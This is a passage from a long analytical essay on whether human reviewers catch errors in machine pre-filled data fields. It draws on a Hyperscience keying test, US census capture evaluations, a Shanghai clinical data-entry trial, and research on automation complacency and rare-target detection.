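Hyperscience, a company that sells document-extraction software, has tested pre-filled fields against empty ones. Its customers often asked to see the software's best guess even when that guess was uncertain, hoping data keyers would work faster. The company's designers gave keyers 100 fields whose pre-filled values contained 50 errors, and another 100 fields that were empty. They timed the work and counted the mistakes.

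Keyers took as long with the pre-filled fields as with the empty ones, and they made 9% more errors. They were especially likely to miss small differences, such as a "1" in place of an "l", and they did worse on long fields such as addresses. The lead designer concluded that pre-filling "had no upside and may have actually hurt performance". The company, Hyperscience, nevertheless offers it as an option. According to *Transcription Settings*, a page of the product manual, the option fills low-confidence fields with the machine's guess and is off by default.

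### What the 9% could mean

Hyperscience doesn't say whether the 9% is a relative increase or nine extra errors in every 100 fields. If keyers get 2 of the 100 empty fields wrong, a relative increase would mean 2.18 errors per 100 pre-filled fields, and an absolute one would mean 11. Assuming keyers never replace a correct value with a wrong one and each of the 50 errors is in a different field, they missed about 4% of the wrong values if the increase is relative and 22% if it is absolute.

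The relative reading is better news for pre-filling than the company's conclusion suggests. Half the values were wrong, so in the earlier notation r = 0.5(1 − c). Setting this equal to 1.09k, where k is the error rate for typing into empty fields, gives 1 − c = 2.18k. If the catch rate stayed the same, a machine with error rate e would leave

r = 2.18k × e

which is less than k whenever e is below about 46%. Under these assumptions, almost any usable machine would make pre-filling more accurate than typing.

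On the absolute reading, the break-even point depends on k. If typists get 2% of fields wrong, pre-filling is more accurate as long as the machine gets fewer than about 9% wrong. At the pooled keying error rate of 0.29% from clinical research, the machine's error rate would have to be below about 1.6%.

Rubber-stamping is still possible under the relative reading. If the 50 fields with wrong values were no harder than the rest, typists would make about half of their errors there, or 0.5k × 100. Reviewers would make all of theirs there, or 1.09k × 100, which is more than twice as many. The correct guesses in the other 50 fields would hide most of this increase in the overall error count.

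An error prevalence of 50% is far above what a clerk would see when checking every field of an invoice. It is less extreme for the queue Hyperscience normally sends to keyers, which contains only doubtful fields. The high prevalence put pre-filling at a disadvantage because keyers had many more errors to miss. But it probably also kept them alert, and they might catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

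It also put pre-filling at a disadvantage on speed. If typing a value takes 4 seconds, confirming one takes 2 and correcting one takes 6, then a batch with half its values wrong takes as long as an empty one. With 10% of the values wrong, the average would fall from 4 seconds to 2.4. These times are invented, but confirming a value is presumably faster than replacing it. Hyperscience also found that keying times varied more with empty fields and took this as a sign that typing has a higher top speed, but it could equally mean that the slowest typists were slower.

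Hyperscience gives neither the number of keyers nor a significance test. A 9% increase could be 12 mistakes instead of 11. If keyers averaged two errors each in the empty fields, it would take roughly 500 keyers for a relative difference of that size to reach twice its standard error. An increase of nine errors per 100 fields would be detectable with only a handful of keyers. A small sample would make the relative result hard to distinguish from chance, though it wouldn't favor either method. Hyperscience also doesn't say whether the two sets of fields were equally difficult or which set the keyers handled first.

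Hyperscience could have had a commercial interest in either result. A company that sells extraction software has a reason to make its machine's guesses look useful. But Hyperscience was explaining why it should not give customers a feature they had asked for, and a null result would have been enough to justify withholding it. The test justifies running a larger one, but it is not enough to settle on a screen design.

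### Look-alike characters and long fields

The errors that keyers missed are the kind that software tends to make. A typist may hit a neighboring key or swap two digits, while a recognition model confuses characters with similar shapes. Hyperscience's *Scoring Transcription Accuracy* gives the example of the machine reading the name "William Zamora DDS" as "William Zamora 00S". Someone typing from the page would probably recognize the abbreviation for a dental degree and enter the letters, but a reviewer comparing the page with the screen sees nearly the same shapes in both places. Hyperscience says its model is more likely to make such errors when its confidence is low, so they are probably common in the fields that reach a keyer.

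Even a careful reviewer might miss some of these errors, because a "1" and an "l" are almost identical in many typefaces. A clearer typeface would help, as would a rule that rejects letters in fields that should contain only digits, but neither would do much to catch a misread digit in an account number.

Hyperscience reports that keyers made "twice as many errors" when checking long pre-filled fields, but doesn't say whether the comparison is with short pre-filled fields or with long fields typed from scratch. If it is with short fields, length alone could explain the difference. For example, if each character has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, an 8-character date is wrong 0.8% of the time and a 40-character address 3.9%. Only a comparison with long fields typed from scratch would show that pre-filling is worse for addresses.

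Short fields can be difficult too. Conklin (2003), in *Evaluation of the Quality of the Data Capture System*, examined how accurately the US Census Bureau had converted the paper forms of the 2000 census into data. On the long form that households mailed back, almost 14% of work addresses for the first person were wrong. On the Spanish-language short form, 9% to 11% of middle initials for the first five people were also wrong. An initial is a single handwritten letter, with no surrounding word to help a person or a machine identify it.

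### Why scanning sometimes beats typing and sometimes loses

Studies of scanned paper forms have more data than the Hyperscience test, but most compare whole procedures instead of two versions of a screen. In the studies that Garza and colleagues pooled, optical scanning left anywhere from 2 to 358 errors per 10,000 fields.

Wahi and colleagues (2008) compared single manual entry with TeleForm, a program that reads scanned forms, on almost 20,000 fields from research forms. Manual entry had the lower error rate. The researchers used a TeleForm feature for paper forms designed in other software, which may have put the program at a disadvantage.

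The comparison doesn't show that TeleForm's operators were approving errors. EPC's *teleform verifier*, a sales page for a later version of the software, describes a system that shows operators only doubtful or invalid data. A character typically bypasses them if the software is at least about 85% confident in it. If Wahi and colleagues used a similar setting, some recognition errors would have entered the data without anyone seeing them. A total for the whole procedure combines these with the errors that operators confirmed.

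Scanning did better in a Danish study. In *Quality of Data Entry Using Single Entry, Double Entry and Automated Forms*, Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen (2012) processed each questionnaire from 200 hip-replacement patients by single entry, double entry and scanning. Patients ticked boxes for most questions, but for one they wrote a number from 0 to 100 to rate their state of health. When the scanning software could not read an answer, an operator settled it.

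| | Tick-box questions (4,776) | Handwritten numbers (99) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors with single entry | 8 | 2 |
| Errors with double entry | 1 | 1 |
| Errors with scanning | 1 | 3 |
| Share sent to an operator | 0.25% to 2.2%, depending on the questionnaire | 20.2% |

For tick boxes, scanning was as accurate as double entry and significantly better than single entry. The software only had to detect a mark in a known place. Paulsen and colleagues had also tested the form templates and written detailed rules for unclear answers beforehand. Operators saw so few of the tick boxes that this result reflects the accuracy of the software and hardly any human review.

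The handwritten numbers gave operators more to do, but there were too few of them to rank the methods. Operators settled about 20 of the 99. Their error rate on those could be anywhere from zero, if all three scanning errors were among the 79 numbers the software accepted, to 15%, if all three were among the operators' 20. Paulsen and colleagues do not say which errors came from the software and which from the operators, or whether the operators saw the software's guess. They also counted an answer as correct whenever all three methods agreed, so a misreading shared by all three methods would not appear in the table.

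Human work before scanning can also lower the error rate. *Evaluation of a computer-assisted data entry procedure* (2003) describes a postal health survey in North Staffordshire, England, that used TeleForm scanning software. Before the returned questionnaires were scanned, staff corrected entries that the software might misread, so they had no machine-read values to accept without checking. A later check of 1,020 scanned questionnaires found errors in only 0.041% of items. The study had no comparison group of forms that staff typed by hand or scanned uncorrected, so it cannot show how much the corrections helped.

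### Errors that bypassed the keyers and errors that they made

Conklin's census evaluation separates the fields the machine accepted from those people keyed. After the census, the Bureau had staff rekey a sample of about 1.5 million forms. Analysts then compared the results with the census data and judged what each respondent had most likely meant.

The machine accepted 78.9% of the handwritten answers and sent the rest to keyers. The typical error rate was 1.0% to 1.1% for accepted handwriting, 1.2% to 1.5% for accepted tick boxes, and 4.8% to 5.3% for fields that the machine rejected and people keyed.

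If the machine accepts a share a of the fields with error rate e, and people get a share q of the remaining fields wrong, the overall error rate is

ae + (1 − a)q

With the midpoint of each range for handwriting and keying, this is 0.789 × 1.07% + 0.211 × 5.05%, or about 1.9%. People keyed about a fifth of the answers, and more than half of the errors are in those answers. The calculation is rough because Conklin's rates are medians across fields and the keyers' rate includes some tick boxes.

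The keyers received the answers that the machine could not read, and they had to follow complicated editing rules. Conklin warns that an entry could be correct under those rules and still count as an error in the evaluation. The results therefore do not show that the keyers were five times less accurate than the machine.

It is also unclear whether the keyers saw the machine's guess. Route Fifty's *Advanced OCR system will capture Census 2000* (1998), a pre-census news article, describes workers verifying low-confidence data and correcting it if needed, which sounds like a pre-filled field. Conklin describes operators looking at a scanned image and keying what they saw, which sounds more like an empty field.

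The evaluation counts cases in which a keyer entered the same wrong value that the machine had rejected. This happened about 1.5% of the time in name fields and 4.6% of the time for the first person's year of birth on the mailed short form. If the keyers could see the rejected value, they may have accepted it in some of these cases. If they couldn't, they probably misread the handwriting the same way the machine had. Both may also have read the page correctly when the respondent had made the mistake, for example by writing the current year instead of a year of birth. Conklin counted the respondent's intended answer as correct, so an accurate copy of a respondent's mistake could still count as an error.

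The Census Bureau later built a system in which people key most handwritten answers from the image. Studds (2009), in *iCADE the Data Capture System of the U.S. Census Bureau*, gives several reasons, including cost. Another is that character recognition needs a lot of repair by keyers to be accurate, and this repair is often slower and less accurate than ordinary keying. Studds gives no figures for that comparison. Repair keyers also get the hardest fields, so they would probably make more errors even if they never saw the software's guess. But the claim fits the equal keying times in the Hyperscience test. Repair may be slower because fixing scattered mistakes interrupts the keyers' rhythm, whereas the Bureau's system can present all the numeric fields together so that keyers stay on the number pad.

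For tick boxes, the Bureau does show clerks the machine's readings. Ink that rubs off in postal equipment can look like an answer, so on some surveys a clerk looks over a screen of about 360 boxes, with the full form on a second monitor, and removes false marks. The clerk then checks the boxes that the machine read as blank and adds any marks it missed. Studds doesn't report what share of the machine's errors clerks catch. The Bureau instead verifies handwritten answers independently, usually on a sample of 3% to 5%.

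## A randomized trial of pre-filled clinical research forms in Shanghai

The account of the Hyperscience test omits the number of keyers and the difficulty of the fields. *Improving the Efficacy of the Data Entry Process for Clinical Research* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports accuracy and time in detail for a larger experiment at a children's hospital in Shanghai, and the results favor pre-filling. The researchers randomly assigned 24 people to two groups of 12. One group filled in research forms by hand from patients' records. The other group had to confirm or correct values that language-processing software had already entered in the same forms. The participants were clinicians or had medical degrees or clinical research experience, and their average age was about 25.

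Each participant had one afternoon to complete the forms for 120 cases, 60 of congenital heart disease and 60 of pneumonia. Each case consisted of an admission record and an imaging report. Some questions were about whether a symptom or condition was present, absent or not mentioned, and others required one or more choices from a list. The heart disease form also had blanks for values such as the size of a hole in the heart.

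The software split the Chinese text into words, picked out the medical terms, worked out whether the record affirmed or denied each one, and linked related terms, such as a defect and its measured size. It then matched the terms to a standard medical vocabulary and filled in the form fields tied to that vocabulary. It did not use a large language model. A reviewer could click a button to highlight the passage a value came from.

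To make the answer key, two researchers independently filled in all the forms without the software, and a third settled their disagreements. All three had helped design the forms.

### Faster and more accurate than typing

The table gives the software's accuracy before review and the median result for each group.

| | Heart disease | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, software alone | 92.77% | 84.15% |
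| Accuracy, manual entry | 90.42% | 84.21% |
| Accuracy, reviewed pre-filling | 97.17% | 92.19% |
| Time per case, manual entry | 104 seconds | 73 seconds |
| Time per case, reviewed pre-filling | 70 seconds | 49 seconds |

Reviewers were significantly more accurate than the manual group on both diseases and took about a third less time. This is the strongest result so far in favor of pre-filling, because the researchers assigned people at random and scored every field against an answer key.

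Han and colleagues put the gain in accuracy at 15% for heart disease and 18% for pneumonia, about twice what the medians suggest. They compared geometric means, which very low scores pull down. A 15% gain implies that the manual group's geometric mean on heart disease was about 84%, yet three quarters of the group scored above 87.75%, so a few people must have done very badly. The reviewers' scores varied little, at least in the middle half of the group, which ranged from 96.83% to 97.44%. Pre-filling may have helped mostly by protecting against careless work, as double entry seemed to do in Las Vegas.

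### A doubtful figure for pneumonia

The software's total score of 84.15% for pneumonia is probably a mistake, because it is hard to reconcile with the published scores for each of the form's three kinds of question.

| Pneumonia questions | Software alone | Manual entry | Reviewed pre-filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present or absent, from the admission record | 88.00% | 70.83% | 88.17% |
| Present or absent, from the chest X-ray report | 94.44% | 91.25% | 95.83% |
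| Multiple choice | 80.83% | 67.50% | 81.25% |

Review raised the score on each kind of question by less than 1.5 percentage points, so it can hardly have raised the total by 8 points. On a mix of questions where the reviewers scored 92.19%, the software would score about 91%.

If so, review improved the pneumonia data by only about one point, and nearly all the advantage over manual entry came from the software. Someone who approved every pneumonia form without reading it would have scored about 91%, seven points more than the typical participant who filled in the forms by hand.

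The heart disease forms are better evidence of how the reviewers performed. Reviewers scored 97.17% on these forms and would have scored 92.77% by approving everything, so they must have corrected many errors. But review did not help on present-or-absent questions from the admission record, where the software alone scored 97.50% and the median reviewer scored 96.81%. This suggests that reviewers introduced slightly more errors than they corrected on those questions.

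### How many machine errors the reviewers confirmed

The 12 reviewers left 1,727 errors. In 1,228 of these (71%), the reviewer had confirmed a wrong pre-filled value. In the other 499, the reviewer had changed the value to a wrong one. Han and colleagues interpret these 499 as cases where the reviewer noticed an error but could not find the right answer. However, their definition also covers correct values that reviewers changed to wrong ones, and they do not count the two separately.

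The 71% is the share of errors remaining after review that were machine errors the reviewers had confirmed, not the share of all machine errors that reviewers missed. It can be high even when reviewers are excellent. A reviewer who caught 99 of 100 machine errors and introduced no new ones would leave one error, so the share would be 100%.

To judge the reviewers, one has to divide the 1,228 confirmed errors by the number of errors that the machine made. Han and colleagues do not give that number, but their published figures allow an estimate. It assumes that every reviewer saw the same pre-filled values, that the accuracy totals give each field equal weight, and that the field counts printed for the two researchers' forms also apply to the reviewers. Those counts are 1,680 fields for heart disease and 1,440 for pneumonia. The software's errors per reviewer are then

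0.0723 × 1,680 + 0.1585 × 1,440 ≈ 121 + 228 ≈ 350

or about 4,200 for all 12 reviewers. Dividing 1,228 by 4,200 gives 29%, so the reviewers confirmed roughly three in ten of the machine's errors.

The true share of machine errors that reviewers confirmed may well be higher. The count of 1,440 fields looks like a misprint for 1,140, because Han and colleagues report 1,081 matching answers as 94.82%, which is correct only for 1,140 fields. With 1,140 fields, the share rises to 34%. If the software's accuracy on pneumonia was also about 91% instead of 84.15%, the software made fewer errors, and the reviewers confirmed about 46% of them.

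The catch rate was therefore between 54% and 71%, counting an error as caught even if the reviewer replaced it with another wrong value. That range includes the 59.5% of typing errors that the Japanese operators caught when they read a colleague's work aloud.

### Why reviewers could miss so much and still do better

With the lower field count, a typical participant in the manual group made about 340 errors over the afternoon. The average reviewer left about 144, of which 102 were wrong pre-filled values that the reviewer had approved. Reviewers still finished with fewer than half as many errors as the manual group because the software had already correctly answered most of the questions that people got wrong unaided. In the residual-error formula, the software's low error rate made up for the reviewers' mediocre catch rate.

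Han and colleagues do not report the manual group's results on the fields that the software got wrong, so it is unclear how many of the 102 errors the reviewers would also have made on an empty form. They might have made many of them anyway. On pneumonia questions about the admission record, for example, people working by hand got 29% of all answers wrong, and they would presumably have missed at least that share of the questions that the software got wrong.

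The results differed for the blanks on the heart disease form, where the software got 5.83% of values wrong and the median reviewer got 3.00% wrong. Of the reviewers' 121 errors in blanks, 105 (87%) were wrong values from the software that they had confirmed. If the median error rate is close to the average, reviewers confirmed wrong values in about 2.6% of all blanks, or 45% of the software's errors.

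The manual group got 3.67% of the blanks wrong. An error rate of 45% on the blanks that the software misread would be about twelve times their average. Some of those blanks probably were much harder than average, because a badly written record can mislead a person as well as a machine. But a twelvefold difference seems too large to explain this way, so pre-filling probably caused a good part of these errors.

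Blanks are also the closest match to invoice fields, since both call for a specific value from the page. Reviewers filled them in a third faster than the manual group, but the small difference in accuracy (97.00% compared with 96.33%) was not statistically significant. This part of the experiment therefore does not support applying the headline gain in accuracy to invoices.

### A weak manual group

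Much of the case for pre-filling depends on the manual group's high median error rates of 9.6% and 15.8%. Garza and colleagues found a pooled error rate of 6.57% for medical records, with individual results ranging from 0.7% to almost 28%, so the manual group's rates were high but not extreme.

The two researchers who prepared the answer key did far better without any software. They gave the same answer in 96.85% of heart disease fields and 94.82% of pneumonia fields. The key treats an answer as correct whenever both gave it, so their average accuracy was at least that high. They therefore did about as well as the reviewers on heart disease and better on pneumonia. The comparison favors them, since the key consists largely of their own answers and they knew the forms well. Still, it suggests training could have closed much of the gap between the two groups.

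The time limit may also have been a problem. Participants had 180 minutes, and Han and colleagues planned to exclude anyone who did not finish. The manual group's median times add up to 177 minutes, or less than 4 seconds for each field, including the time to read the records. The reviewers' median times add up to about 119 minutes. People in the manual group may have hurried to finish. If so, more time would have improved their accuracy, and it might also have increased the time saved by pre-filling.

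Accuracy barely changed in a hepatitis B study where people were already careful. In *Automated data collection tool for real-world cohort studies of chronic hepatitis B*, manual collection from paper records was 98.65% accurate, and software whose output staff checked was 98.66% accurate. But the software cut the average time per patient from 64 minutes to less than 4. The time saving looks more likely to carry over to other workplaces than a gain in accuracy.

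### Other limits of the experiment

Each group had only 12 people, so a few poor performers could shift its average a lot. The published confidence interval for the accuracy gain on heart disease is 4% to 120%, but the upper limit appears to be another misprint, since the underlying figures give about 28%. Even with that correction, the gain could be anywhere from trivial to very large.

The experiment also lasted only one afternoon, in a quiet room, with software that was new to the reviewers. Reviewers who use the same software for months might learn where it tends to make errors, or they might stop checking its output. Han and colleagues had tried to earn the reviewers' trust by making the software at least as accurate as manual entry and by linking each value to its source. They suggest that too much trust may explain why reviewers confirmed so many errors.

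Five of the eight researchers, including the one who analyzed the data, listed an affiliation with Synyi Research, whose engineers helped develop the software. Han and colleagues declared no conflicts of interest. Random assignment and a key prepared without the software limit how much these ties could bias the result, but a replication by people with no stake in the product would be useful.

The age of the software matters less for the comparison with manual entry, because pre-filling has also improved accuracy in studies of language models. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (Neuse, Janssen and colleagues, 2026), accuracy rose from 68% to 89% when four clinicians reviewed pre-filled values. In *OphthoACR (Ophthalmology Automated Chart Review)* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a non-randomized study, it rose from 82% to 97%. The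 share of errors that reviewers confirm is harder to generalize to newer models, because they make fewer errors and different ones.

### The software as a second extractor

Han and colleagues propose a different use for the software. They write that in clinical research, at least two investigators usually enter the data for each case independently, and a clinical research associate then reviews the entries. The software could replace one investigator in this double entry. It would send its values straight to the associate, and the human investigator would fill in an empty form without seeing the software's values.

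They did not test the idea, but their heart disease figures allow a rough estimate of its effect. Suppose the software gets 7.23% of fields wrong, the investigator gets 9.58% wrong, and their errors are independent. Suppose also that when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer half the time. The investigator would then repeat about 5% of the software's errors, and the two entries would differ in about 16% of fields, or four or five on each 28-field form. If the associate resolved one in twenty of these differences wrongly, about 1.1% of fields would end up wrong, compared with 2.8% for pre-filled forms after review.

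That advantage depends on people and software making errors in different fields. If the investigator repeats 30% of the software's errors, the final error rate is about 2.9%, and adding the second entry is no more accurate than pre-filling. That share is plausible, since independent coders at NCHS seem to have repeated about a third of each other's errors.

Like retyping invoices, the proposal saves labor only if a study would otherwise pay two people to enter everything. *Adherence to ecological momentary assessment studies in children and adolescents with psychopathology*, a review of 130 studies, later used software this way, with a commercial language-model tool as the second coder for 63 of them. The person who had coded a study first also resolved most of the disagreements with the software. This takes less work than bringing in a third person, but the first coder could defend their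 own mistake or accept a wrong suggestion.

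## Whether reviewers catch fewer errors as the machine improves

The reviewers in Han and colleagues' study accepted between three and five of every ten machine errors, working with software that got roughly one field in ten wrong. Newer software makes fewer errors, and the calculations so far have mostly assumed that reviewers still catch the same share of them. If reviewers catch a smaller share as errors become rare, a more accurate machine improves the final data less than expected, and at some point the review is no longer worth its cost.

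Psychologists have three main explanations for why reviewers might catch fewer errors as the machine improves. Reviewers' attention can fade as they work through a long queue. They can also learn to trust a machine that has usually been right, and look at the source less often. And when errors are rare, they may want stronger evidence before calling a value wrong, so they look at a doubtful one and let it pass.

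Fatigue and learned trust call for different remedies, since a break might restore a tired clerk's attention but probably wouldn't make a clerk trust the software less. The explanations also overlap. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review, gives attention a central role in both automation bias and complacency, the usual name for poor monitoring of a trusted machine.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

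Much of the evidence on learned trust comes from flight simulations on a desktop computer. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people in two experiments. In one, participants steered with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand for four half-hour sessions, while a computer routine monitored the gauges and fixed malfunctions. Participants had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

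After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were catching far fewer of its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) describe what appears to be the same experiment, with 24 adults, in more detail in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in each ten-minute block. The routine caught 14 (87.5%) at high reliability and 9 (56.25%) at low reliability, leaving the person two or seven to find. After the first 40 minutes, the variable group was catching more than 80% of the routine's failures, while the constant group's catch rate stayed low. The researchers switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes, and the constant group improved but did not catch up with the variable group.

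Fading attention cannot explain this gap, because both groups watched the gauges for the same length of time and the variable group got better. The researchers had predicted the result from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and then stop revising it. A changing routine makes such a view harder to form.

Within the constant group, people whose routine missed two malfunctions per block did about as well as people whose routine missed seven. This seems to be evidence against the idea that reviewers get worse as machines improve, but the comparison was small. If half of the 24 participants were in the constant group, there were only six people at each level of reliability. Both routines were also much less reliable than software that gets 98% of fields right, so the result is weak evidence of what happens when a machine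 improves from 90% to 99%.

Two other details limit what the experiment implies for a review queue. First, the experimenters told participants to focus on steering and fuel because the gauges were automated, so some of the neglect was obedience to instructions. They did also say that the routine was imperfect and needed supervision. Second, in the 1993 paper, people caught failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, however reliable the routine was. A clerk who only reviews invoices may be closer to that condition than to a busy pilot, but this may not be true of a clerk who also answers the phone.

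It is also unclear which group a clerk resembles. Extraction software may have a steady error rate overall but do well on familiar invoice layouts and badly on new ones. If the clerk notices the difference, it might keep them alert, as the alternating routine did.

### Where the level of reliability mattered

Later experiments with more reliable machines did find that the level of reliability affected monitoring. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. The researchers also tested whether people would notice a single failure over three sessions. As reliability increased, people trusted the system more and monitored it less well, and at realistic levels of reliability their monitoring was severely impaired. Monitoring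 also declined as people gained experience with the system, and was poorer on more demanding displays.

The decline with experience is consistent with people learning to trust the machine, though boredom could also cause it. An earlier dissertation, Bailey's *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (2004), found that people who reported more trust in automation monitored less well overall. Trust may have caused the poor monitoring, but people who monitor poorly also see fewer failures and so have less reason to distrust the machine.

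Singh, Tiwari and Singh tested 120 non-pilots on a similar flight task and found more complacency when reliability was high and constant. In *System Reliability, Trust, and Complacency in Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring*, some participants worked with a system that issued only one incorrect alert, and none of them rejected that alert.

*Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, by Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, reports the most useful experiment on whether people catch fewer errors as the machine improves. In it, 65 engineering students did a version of the same three flight tasks for 30 minutes. Four groups had alarms of different reliability, and a fifth had no alarm. The alarm was meant to light up when a gauge went wrong, but the student still had to find the gauge and press a key. The last column of the table is the alarm's miss rate multiplied by the students' miss rate, assuming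 that students dealt with every malfunction that set off the alarm.

| Malfunctions the alarm caught | Alarm failures the students caught | Malfunctions missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| 68.75% | 74.9% | 7.9% |
| 75% | 70.5% | 7.4% |
| 87.5% | 57.7% | 5.3% |
| 93.75% | 51.3% | 3.0% |

The students' catch rate fell from three quarters to about half as the alarm improved, but the decline was not statistically significant. Each group had 13 students, and the best alarm failed only once in each ten-minute block, so the students using it faced 39 failures in total and caught 20. A real decline of this size would be hard to confirm with so few failures.

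Even if the decline is real, better alarms still gave better results. All four groups with an alarm detected more malfunctions in total than the group without one, and by the last ten minutes the four no longer differed significantly. Onnasch and colleagues argue that researchers should judge the person and the machine together, and criticize earlier studies for judging only the person. They cite Wickens and Dixon's (2007) meta-analysis of 22 studies, in which joint performance rose steadily with the machine's reliability. Below about 70% reliability, people did worse with the machine than without it.

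Eye tracking showed that students with the two most reliable alarms spent less time looking at the gauges and more time on steering, which was arguably sensible. Students whose alarm was 93.75% reliable underestimated its reliability, putting it at 87% on average, but they still missed about half of its failures. A clerk could likewise estimate the software's error rate realistically and still check too little.

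### How rare errors raise the threshold

Learned trust concerns how often a reviewer looks at a value, but the reviewer must then decide whether the value is wrong. Researchers often analyze such decisions with signal detection theory, which lets them separately measure how well a reviewer can tell wrong values from correct ones and how much evidence the reviewer needs before calling a value wrong.

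Suppose a clerk compares each value on the screen with the scan and gets some impression of a mismatch. Wrong values usually give a stronger impression than correct ones, but a smudge can make a correct value look wrong, and a misread digit can look fine. Let x be the strength of the impression. For correct values, x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For wrong values, the distribution has the same shape but its mean is d′, called the sensitivity. The clerk calls a value wrong if x is above a threshold t. The catch rate c (the hit rate, in the language of the theory) and the rate of wrong changes f (the false-alarm rate) are then

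c = Φ(d′ − t) and f = Φ(−t)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Psychologists usually measure the threshold from the midpoint between the two distributions and call it the decision criterion.

The reviewer in the first example caught 80% of errors and wrongly changed one correct value in a thousand. Those rates correspond to d′ = 3.93 and t = 3.09. If t rises to 3.93 with d′ unchanged, the reviewer catches only 50% of errors and wrongly changes about 4 correct values in 100,000. The reviewer can still tell right values from wrong ones as well as before, but now lets more doubtful values pass.

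Some of this caution is reasonable. When errors are rare, a value that looks slightly odd is probably a correct value on a bad scan. To leave as few wrong fields as possible, the clerk should put the threshold at the point where a value is equally likely to be right or wrong. If e is the machine's error rate, that point is

t = d′/2 + ln((1 − e)/e)/d′

The table applies this rule to 10,000 fields, keeping d′ at 3.93.

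| Machine's error rate | Catch rate | Confirmed errors | Wrong changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 80 | 52 |
| 1% | 79% | 21 | 9 |
| 0.1% | 58% | 4 | 1 |

Even a clerk who never tires and never overtrusts the machine would therefore catch a smaller share of errors as the machine improved. But the rule treats confirming a wrong value and changing a correct one as equally bad. If paying the wrong account costs 100 times as much as querying a correct one, the threshold should be much lower. At a 1% error rate, the clerk should then catch about 98% of errors and query about 2.5% of correct values.

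### Experiments with rare targets

Research on rare targets grew out of worries about radiology and airport security, where people look for things that are almost never there. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) made it widely known that people often miss rare targets. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% in an artificial baggage-screening task quadrupled the miss rate. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in 10% of images or fewer.

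The miss rate rose fourfold when targets were 50 times rarer, so the searchers would have missed about one-twelfth as many targets in the same number of images.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the largest synthesis of these experiments, supports the idea of a shifting threshold. It pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition with rare targets and one where targets appeared about half the time. When targets were rare, people's threshold moved 1.80 standard deviations toward answering "no target" (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), while their sensitivity hardly changed. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices, so experience alone may not protect a reviewer.

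The true shift may be smaller, since small studies tended to find the largest effects, which can mean that researchers left weaker results unpublished. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Caruso and colleagues think the larger effects in small studies more likely come from real differences between the experiments, and they doubt that missing studies would overturn the result.

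Feedback is more relevant to invoice review. The shift was about one standard deviation larger in experiments where people learned after every image whether they had answered correctly, probably because constant confirmation that there was no target teaches people not to expect one. Caruso and colleagues therefore warn that laboratory experiments may overstate the effect for workplaces where people get little or no immediate feedback. A clerk who confirms an invoice total seldom learns right away whether it was correct.

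They also describe an experiment by Papesh and colleagues in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same unfamiliar face. This is more like checking a field than searching a suitcase for a gun, because the person compares two things whose locations are known. Participants missed more mismatches when mismatches were rare, but only if they received feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, people even called more borderline cases targets as true targets became rarer.

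The experiments also cover a different range of error rates. Most of the rare-target conditions had targets in 2% to 5% of images, and all were compared with a rate near 50%. An extraction model whose error rate improves from 10% to 1% is never near 50%. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift grew by about 0.05 standard deviations for every percentage point of difference in prevalence, which implies a shift of only about half a standard deviation for a nine-point drop. But the best threshold depends on the odds of an error, and those odds fall by a slightly larger factor from 10% to 1% than from 50% to 10%. The experiments do not show which estimate is better for fields.

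### Misses that come from not paying attention

A higher threshold is only one reason people miss rare targets. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) list two others: people may stop searching sooner, or their eyes may be drawn less to items that resemble the target. A clerk checking one known field has little to search, but a clerk glancing over a form with 20 fields could well stop too soon. Mixing known targets into the task improved detection in Becker and colleagues' experiments, which is some support for seeded errors.

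Habit may also contribute. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people sometimes get used to making the same response and give it too quickly. Clicking Complete review on one correct invoice after another could have this effect. Making people wait does not seem to be enough, since Becker and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a forced delay did not remove the effect of rarity.

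A recent experiment suggests that mind wandering accounts for many of the misses researchers had attributed to the rarity of the target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analyzed data from 60 people who searched for a letter T among Ls on 1,420 displays. The T appeared 10% of the time for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the program asked whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. Nobody received feedback on accuracy.

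People were more likely to miss rare targets, even without feedback. They were also less accurate when their minds wandered. In most of the analyses, target rarity added little to the researchers' predictions once they knew whether someone had been paying attention. Dewis and colleagues do not attribute the whole effect to mind wandering, because some of the statistical models performed almost equally well and two decades of earlier work suggests that rarity also has a direct effect.

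The evidence that rare targets make people's minds wander is mixed. The rare-target group reported more mind wandering on displays that contained a target, but there was no clear difference on displays without one. The data are also self-reported, and the frequent questions may have drawn people's attention back to the task.

Counts of wrong changes could help separate lapses of attention from a higher threshold for changing a value. Suppose the clerk who catches 80% of errors and wrongly changes 0.1% of correct values starts confirming three fields in every eight without looking. Both rates fall by three eighths, to 50% and about 0.06%. A threshold high enough to cut the catch rate to 50% would almost eliminate wrong changes. In 10,000 fields with 1% errors, the inattentive clerk would make about six wrong changes and the overcautious one would probably make none, so telling them apart would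 take many fields. These counts also could not show why a clerk had stopped looking, since boredom and trust would produce the same pattern.

### Errors that were common and still got through

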